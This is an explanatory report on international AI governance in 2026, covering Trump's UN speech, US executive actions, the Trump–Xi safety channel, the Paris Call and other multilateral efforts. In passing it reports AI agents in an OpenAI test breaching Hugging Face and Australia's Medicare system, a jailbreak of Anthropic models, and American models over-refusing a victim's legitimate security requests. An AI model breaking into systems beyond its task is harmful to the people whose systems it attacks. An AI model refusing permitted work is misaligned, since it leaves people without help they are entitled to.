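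He then said that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as quoted by Kovac (2026) in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. Griffing has "global" instead of "globalist". Stan (2026) found no official White House transcript on the day of the speech and warned in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that news outlets' versions differed. Most reporters heard "globalist", which Trump uses as an insult for people he thinks put international institutions ahead of their own countries.

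Trump claimed that "the very same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years were now saying the same about AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces the twelve-year figure to a 2018 UN report, which estimated how soon the world might pass 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and did not predict that everyone would die. Trump also said the planet had been cooling, but it has warmed by about 0.45°C in the past twelve years.

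Even if the climate warnings had been wrong, that would be weak evidence against the AI warnings. Many of the people raising the alarm that September built AI systems for a living and had nothing to do with climate forecasts. The comparison fits Guterres better, since he has warned about both. It also fits Ansari, a former UN climate adviser, though nothing in the coverage suggests Trump had her in mind. Some of the warnings were also modest. The day before the speech, the UN's scientific panel on AI issued a brief on the Hugging Face breach. According to Borenstein's summary, the panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. A small chance of a very large loss can justify precautions, as it does when people insure their houses.

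Trump's main argument was economic. He said that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that he was "not going to stifle" its growth. He also claimed a large US lead over China and, in a Fox News account that Stan cites, said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". He acknowledged some danger, saying that every major new technology "brings challenges" and that "we have to be careful".

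Trump proposed to handle those challenges through law enforcement. *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed* (Rozen and Slattery, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice." The department can prosecute crimes and sue companies under existing laws, but it has no general power to make a company test a model before release or report an accident. The main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, so prosecutors would struggle to apply it to the Hugging Face breach, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. The department also enforces antitrust law, which might make rival companies afraid to agree on the slowdown that Amodei wanted.

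Trump got more attention for renaming AI. He said government documents would now call it "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and OpenAI's leaders used it in that sense when they wrote in November about limiting superintelligence. If American officials apply the word to all AI, a negotiator who proposes a limit on superintelligence will first have to explain that the limit does not cover less capable AI, such as spam filters.

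Trump was speaking to other governments, less than an hour after Guterres had made his own appeal to them, and was not responding to Ansari's letter. According to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report from China's state news agency Xinhua, Guterres wanted the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. Judging by his remarks, Trump would presumably refuse Ansari's request if her "global framework" meant an organisation with authority over American companies. It is unclear from the speech whether he would accept standards that the United States helped write and each country applied for itself.

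### The administration's record since 2025

The administration had taken a similar position from its first weeks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States refused to sign the declaration, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He left room for international rules that helped the technology grow. The administration was more hostile in its AI Action Plan that July, which accused several international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and promised to counter Chinese influence in them.

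Trump had been warmer about working with the UN in his September 2025 speech to the General Assembly. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. dwkcommentaries' blog post *President Trump Addresses the United Nations* records his hope that the UN could play a "constructive role". His offer was close to what Ansari asks, except that AI would be used to enforce an agreement on weapons rather than be the subject of the rules. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies. Trump's statements in 2026 were closer to Kratsios's position than to his own 2025 speech.

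### Voluntary review and compulsory restrictions

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for the government to review frontier models before release if their developers agree. The White House has kept the framework containing the details confidential. According to a letter that ARI (2026) posted in September, the framework gives federal officials priority access to new models. The letter's 28 signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, to Public Citizen, a progressive one.

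The signers accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of the framework for national security. But they argued that a process only the largest companies can read puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could let those companies shape the rules in their own favour. When Gold reported on 6 October that the framework was still unpublished, two Democratic senators were asking about industry influence on it. The secrecy also affects other governments, which cannot align their tests with an American process they have not seen.

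The administration does not always leave the choice to companies. Five Democratic senators described one case in an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to immediately cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department had cited a national security concern, which turned out to involve a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later.

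Trump has reminded companies of this power. In a Truth Social post after Amodei's essay, he called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and said the only safeguard it needed was a president with a high IQ. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in the same post Trump wrote of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This suggests that Trump objects less to controlling AI companies than to sharing that control with Congress or other countries.

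Some of his officials acted as though the danger were real. Before the summit with Xi, Treasury Secretary Bessent was discussing with his Chinese counterpart how the two governments would notify each other of serious AI incidents. Such talks would have little point if the risk were a hoax. Bessent may have disagreed with the president, or he and Trump may have agreed that Trump would reassure investors and voters while Bessent prepared for accidents. It is hard to tell which from their public statements.

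Some Republicans in Congress wanted the White House to do more. On 24 September Senator Todd Young of Indiana asked Secretary of State Rubio for formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts, so that officials could better understand the threat. He warned that attackers using AI could target hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). The next day an opinion column, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), called the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules.

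### The meeting with Xi

CBS News reported that Trump and Xi met on 24 September and agreed to set up an AI safety channel. Trump had rejected a global scheme to control AI two days earlier, but the two positions are compatible because a channel between two governments has no staff with authority over American companies, and either president can stop using it. Trump had also planned a state dinner for Xi and expected Altman and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, to attend. Altman had just endorsed a slowdown, and Huang had called the fears behind it overblown.

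Gold's column contrasts Xi's position with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". If Xi was more willing than Trump to discuss rules, the administration could not blame Beijing alone for the lack of them. Xi's willingness would still need testing in negotiations, since a government that is behind in a technology has a reason to favour limits on the country that is ahead.

The channel alone would meet only one part of Ansari's request. The American president did raise the subject with another government, but the channel covers only two countries and deals with accidents after they begin, without changing how companies develop their models.

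The channel could also give American officials a reason to support a law requiring American companies to report incidents, because the officials would have to warn China promptly. Other countries could adopt whatever definition of an incident the two governments agreed on. Ansari had signed the Meeks letter, which asked for such a channel, so she evidently thought talks with China were worthwhile.

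### Losing ground to China

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Trump and Guterres "both push people to pick a team". He thought the interesting debate was about which mechanisms would keep powerful autonomous systems under control. Several objections to international rules depend on which mechanism a government has in mind.

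The administration most often objects that rules would slow America down while China caught up. Speaker Johnson and other House Republican leaders said in March that the country needed to beat China in the AI race. Huang's view that the fears were overblown supports the same policy, though his company profits when others train more and larger models.

A rule that applied only to American companies could well cost them their lead, but a shared rule would slow Chinese companies too. Suppose that American companies are six months ahead and stop improving their models for six months. The result depends on what Chinese companies do in the meantime:

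| Chinese progress during the American pause | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| Full speed | None |
| A third of the usual speed, in secret | 4 months |
| None | 6 months |

This is a simplification, because Chinese developers could use a pause to study and copy American methods. But it shows why someone who worries about the race might still prefer a shared limit to a unilateral one. If the United States leads China "by a lot", as Trump told the General Assembly, a mutual pause would preserve that lead. Beijing might refuse a pause for that reason, or ask for access to American chips in return.

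The senators who wrote in August argued that the lack of clear rules was already helping China. They wrote that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, and that the victim of the OpenAI breach had to investigate it with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests. The share price is weak evidence, since investors may have had other reasons to buy. The second example is stronger, but it also complicates the case for stricter rules. The American models refused because of their safeguards, and companies under stricter rules might make models refuse more often. The senators blamed unpredictable government for making companies overcautious, and wanted Congress to replace ad hoc decisions with public standards.

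Some Republicans reject the idea that the United States must choose between AI rules and AI leadership. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania co-chairs the Problem Solvers Caucus, whose members told Trump that America could protect its security, strengthen its technological leadership and set the rules at the same time. They asked for international standards on safe and secure development, which would delay a company far less than a pause would.

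### Cheating

Opponents of an agreement worry most about the middle row of that table. In a May 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the United States could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue developing it. The Chinese government can raise the same concern about the United States, and can add that American presidents withdraw from agreements their predecessors made.

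Inspectors could catch some cheating and would not need to catch all of it. In the example above, inspectors who caught any progress faster than a tenth of the normal rate would limit the loss to about 18 days over a six-month pause. That loss would be acceptable to a country with a six-month lead but not to one with a two-week lead.

The harm from cheating also depends on the rule. If China breaks a promise to report accidents, the United States knows no less than it did before the promise. A cap on training is riskier, because the side that complies gives up progress that the side that cheats can still make. Other rules protect the country that follows them. A government that makes its companies keep agents securely inside their test environments protects its own hospitals and banks first, so it would have good reason to enforce the rule even if its rival did not. The risk of cheating is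 therefore a serious argument against a cap without inspections, but a poor one against talks on containment or emergency warnings.

### The power of international bodies

Trump's shipping example shows what he fears from an international organisation. In 2025, governments in the International Maritime Organization were close to adopting a charge on ships' emissions. The United States threatened penalties against the plan's supporters, and in October members voted to postpone the decision for a year. Trump told the General Assembly that the organisation had been acting secretly, but governments had negotiated and approved the plan in public in spring 2025.

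He has a better point about how such bodies work. Under the shipping treaty, changes to technical rules can take effect unless enough governments object in time. An AI agreement could give an expert body similar power to tighten limits on training, and a few years later American companies might face limits that Congress had never debated. Supporters of such a treaty have to explain how a government could challenge a change it disliked. One answer is to let each new limit lapse unless member governments approve it, though this would slow updates.

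Most of the proposals from that September would not create such a body. Each government would decide whether to adopt OpenAI's standards. The General Assembly can only recommend rules on AI, and the United States has a veto in the Security Council. Staying out of international talks would not free American companies from foreign rules, because the European Union already applies its AI Act to those that sell there.

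The day after Trump's speech, Altman and Amodei, whose companies would have to follow the rules, briefed the Security Council on the case for international cooperation. Their support should not settle the matter, since large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that smaller rivals cannot. That is a reason to read their proposals carefully, but it does not make international rules a threat to American sovereignty.

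### Domestic rules first

Another view is that Congress should pass an American law before the president tries to lead other countries. The Republicans who joined Trahan and Beyer's letter that month, including Jay Obernolte, wanted House leaders to move AI bills quickly. The five senators had also asked for a statute in August. None of them argued that diplomacy should wait, but their requests support a practical case for passing a law first. A president has little to offer other governments if he cannot make American companies test their models. American negotiators who asked China to publish its safety rules in September would also have had to explain why their own framework was secret.

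An international agreement can come before the domestic law, as when the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty about eighteen months before the law to carry it out was in place. Waiting for a law also strengthens the objection about China, because members of Congress can refuse to bind American companies until Chinese ones face the same limits. If each government waits for the other, neither acts. An international agreement could prevent this by making both countries' rules take effect together.

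Trump opposed new regulation both at home and abroad, so he was not arguing for domestic rules first. He offered the Justice Department instead. Ansari belonged to the House minority, and a president willing to start talks would have given her a way to make progress while Congress was stuck.

### Risks that cross borders

Supporters of international rules argue that a failure in one country can hurt people in another. Guterres made this argument at the UN, and Meeks and other House Democrats had already made it to the administration. Young's warning about hospitals and electric grids also supports it, because attackers can reach both from abroad.

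A clear example became public on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had breached Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, later reported that the breach had happened in June and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Australian law could not have stopped an American company from running the agent, and the Australian government had no way of knowing what was happening inside it. A duty to warn affected countries would have helped.

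The world may not need a single framework. Most of the companies that build the most capable models are in the United States and China, so good laws in both countries would protect everyone else from many accidents. An American who prefers domestic regulation can reasonably say that the best protection for Australia is a strict American law. But by the same reasoning, Americans would depend on Chinese law for protection from Chinese systems, and they have no vote on it. That gives even a president who dislikes international bodies a reason to seek commitments from China.

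### Influence over the rules

OpenAI and the Problem Solvers Caucus both wanted the United States to lead in setting the rules. The country has the strongest AI companies and controls much of the supply of advanced chips, so other governments have reason to accept terms from it that they would not accept from a weaker partner. That advantage will shrink if the country's lead does.

A supporter of Trump's policy could answer that a country so far ahead does not need anyone's agreement, because it can decide who gets its chips and models and let others adjust. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June demonstrated that power, but it also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Cutting off access works best as a threat that a government rarely carries out, and it cannot make a Chinese laboratory test its models.

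Technical leadership does not automatically make others follow. In his speech, Trump said he hoped the rest of the world would adopt the name "superintelligence". Borenstein noted that the leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence".

### Public opinion

In the spring of 2025, Gallup surveyed about 3,100 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology and national security. When asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

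The first result suggests that Trump's refusal to slow AI for the sake of safety was unpopular, but the survey is a poor guide to support for the Ansari letter. The pollsters asked about American rules, but not about an agreement with other governments or what China would do if American companies slowed down. Since most respondents wanted both safety rules and an American lead, their answers might change a lot if they were asked about a treaty that China could secretly break. The survey also took place more than a year before the Hugging Face breach.

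## What other governments did without American leadership

While House Democrats were still circulating Ansari's letter, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was calling other leaders about AI. He told a reporter that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published on 16 September, he was reacting to warnings from inside the AI industry such as Hubinger's. Five days later, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal that twenty other leaders had joined. Several more efforts followed that autumn, and governments and companies made promises about testing and shutting down models but agreed on no binding rules.

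### The Finnish and Norwegian call

In the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold.

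Under the threshold idea, governments might agree, for example, that an AI system able to do a full cycle of AI research without people would cross a threshold. If a company built one, the institution would call a meeting to decide what to do. It would first need to learn that the system existed, and most of the people who would know work for American and Chinese companies. The leaders did not propose giving the institution any power to stop a company.

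Nothing in the call is binding. Roytburg describes the leaders as urging binding safety measures, which fairly describes their aim. But they used the word "mandatory" in a request to companies, and none of them promised to pass a law.

At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed the call, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported a total of 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Just over half of the original 20 were European, and the others included Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the first list. The United States and China did not sign. France and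 Britain did not sign at first either, but both argued for international rules at the Security Council two days later, so not signing did not always mean opposition.

### Carney's "technology stability" body

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and one of the signers, also proposed a "technology stability" body. He may well have had the Financial Stability Board in mind as a model, since the names are similar and he chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set it up in 2009 after the financial crisis.

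The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. Its members agree on standards, put them into their national rules and review each other's progress. The board isn't based on a treaty and can't force members to do anything. A similar body for AI could start quickly, because no legislature would have to approve a treaty.

The financial board includes American regulators, who supervise many of the world's largest banks. An AI board without the United States would lack that advantage. If those regulators had stayed out in 2009, the other members could have agreed on how much capital a bank should hold but could not have made a New York bank hold it across its whole business.

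### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and called a meeting on AI and international security. It took place the day after Trump rejected international control of AI. The guest speakers were Altman, Amodei, Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to Roytburg, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also invited, but *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese report of the meeting by 尚 and 谭 (2026), lists neither among the guests.

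Bengio asked for the most. He called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. OpenAI had ruled out licences two days earlier in its plan for shared standards. Bengio also wanted countries to agree on one definition of an AI incident and one reporting system.

Altman's requests included secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of new threats. Unlike a hotline between two governments, these could warn a power company directly. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Governments could easily accept this ban, since a treaty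 has banned biological weapons since 1975. It would add most if they also agreed to make AI companies block their systems from helping people develop these weapons.

Both chief executives said their companies would slow down if they recognised a threat. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models since the executives called for a slower pace earlier that month. The companies may have judged those models safe, so the releases don't prove that either promise was false. An international rule would address the problem of companies making that judgement themselves.

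The governments in the room disagreed about who should make the rules:

- France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted countries to write them together within the UN.
- Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said the risks were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", as quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation but warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced other countries to take sides. He urged governments to promote open-source models.
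- Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide on its own controls, and that any talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

Fu's warning is a problem for the American-led coalition that Amodei and OpenAI had proposed, because a group that sets standards without China is close to what he warned about. Russia insisted on consensus, which would let any one government block a result.

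The Chinese report mentions no decision. The United States can veto any binding resolution in the council, so after Kratsios's statement there was little chance of one. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain will seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 works by consensus, and the United States, China and Russia are also members.

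### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. Unlike the September call, the resulting declaration had AI companies among its signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Four research and civil society groups supported it.

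The declaration stayed open to new signers. By the next morning, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, including new signers Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It listed only nine companies because the Japanese company Sakana AI was missing. The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

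The signers' promises cover most of the subjects that negotiators of a global framework would discuss, but they left the hardest questions open:

| Subject | What the signers said they would do | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format | Which results should stop a release |
| Outside evaluators | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
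| Shutdown | Developers will have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use | When a company must use it |
| Incidents | Strengthen information sharing; explore whether a new mechanism would help | Who must report, to whom and how fast |
| Liability | Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | What the laws should contain |
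| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | When the channels will open |

The shutdown promise is the strongest because it covers internal tests like the one behind the July breach. But a shutdown mechanism helps only after someone at the company notices the problem.

The signers set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The signers could have agreed, for example, that nobody would release a model able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Without a common limit, two companies could get the same test result and make opposite decisions while both kept their promise. Some other promises are easier to check. In a year, anyone will be able to see whether the signers have opened the public repository of evaluation results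 they promised.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions, which shows that the administration was willing to hear about the plan and perhaps to influence it. Google makes some of the most capable models, so its absence left a large gap in the proposed testing framework.

Fifty-eight countries supported the declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris in February 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. The November 2026 group was much smaller, but it included Britain and two of the leading American developers, and its text was more specific about dangerous models.

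Some of the signers continued in smaller groups. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 12 November, Norway and Britain agreed to cooperate on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

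### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Ansari also used the phrase "global framework", but Guterres added the deadline and the call for independent oversight.

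Governments would have to agree to any framework a secretary-general proposes. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea for nearly all of that year. It is unclear whether any government has taken up the deadline.

A year is a short time, but governments settled the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty within a year of receiving identical American and Soviet drafts. In November 2026 the United States and China had no common draft of wider AI rules, so Guterres was asking other countries to start without the kind of shared draft that had sped up the nuclear talks.

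### What the American absence costs

Other governments can still influence American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the US government did not. In 2024 Britain's AI safety institute and its American counterpart tested one of Anthropic's models before release. But a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it. The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to comply with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities". Those authorities would presumably be American for work done in an American laboratory, and as of November 2026 Congress had not passed federal safety standards for frontier models.

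The American government can also cut off access that a company wants to give. After the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a foreign institute testing either model would presumably have had to stop. If the United States belonged to an agreement on testing, other members could at least ask it to exempt their evaluators from such orders.

Some other countries have influence over the supply of chips. The Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the Paris Call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials. But American companies design most of the chips that train frontier models, and American export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. Without American help, a coalition would have trouble tracking AI chips around the world or withholding them from a company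 that skipped its safety tests. Many of the coalition's members also want to buy those chips for their own data centres, which gives them a reason to avoid a dispute with Washington.

A coalition without the United States may lack information most of all, because it has to rely on what the companies choose to tell it or on laws in its own members' markets. Albanese was among the leaders who called for shared incident reports on 21 September, two days before he announced the Medicare breach. The other signers could not have warned Australia, because they had no source inside OpenAI either.

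These countries could also build advanced AI themselves. In November 2025, the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a proposal by Bengio and several research institutions for countries to pool their computing infrastructure, data and talent, because so few actors control the most capable AI. If the project succeeded, its members would have a model that Washington could not switch off, and staff who understood the technology well enough to regulate it. It would also add another competitor to the AI race, which many of the same people want to slow.

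### Rules that companies follow everywhere

Some people think other governments do not need to wait for the United States. The day after the Security Council meeting, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published a statement by its president in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre urged every country to require licences before companies develop or release advanced systems, to make companies and their executives liable for harm, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement. Each country would shut out of its market any company that could not meet basic safety requirements. Countries could do all of this without a treaty, because each government already controls what companies may sell in its own market.

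If enough large markets set the same rule, companies may find it cheaper to follow it everywhere, as happened with phone chargers. In 2022 the European Union passed a law requiring new phones to have a USB-C charging port by the end of 2024. Apple had argued that such a rule would hold back innovation, but in September 2023 it put USB-C ports on its new iPhones worldwide, including those sold in the United States, which had no such law.

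Safety testing before release could work the same way. A company usually trains one model for the whole world, so if European law makes it test the model for dangerous abilities and fix what it finds, Americans get the safer model too. Rules about how a company treats its users are easier to confine to one region. In 2018, shortly before a strict European privacy law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion non-European users to terms governed by American law. An AI company could likewise limit extra safeguards to its European customers.

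A company can also refuse to sell in a market whose rules it dislikes. Norway alone could not make OpenAI change a model, because OpenAI would lose little by leaving. The European Union, with about 450 million people, is much harder to leave. It passed its AI Act without American involvement, and the law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Developers that break these rules can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

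The comparison with chargers is weakest for accidents inside a laboratory, because an AI agent being tested in California can break into a computer in Paris, while a phone in Apple's design studio cannot hurt anyone in Europe. The AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, so it would probably not have covered the models in OpenAI's July test if the company had never released them. Governments could make market access depend on how a company behaves during development, as Aguirre's first licence would. Drug regulators already do something similar when they inspect foreign factories before allowing a medicine into the country. Those inspections require the manufacturer's cooperation, and a government that objects to foreign inspectors can make them difficult.
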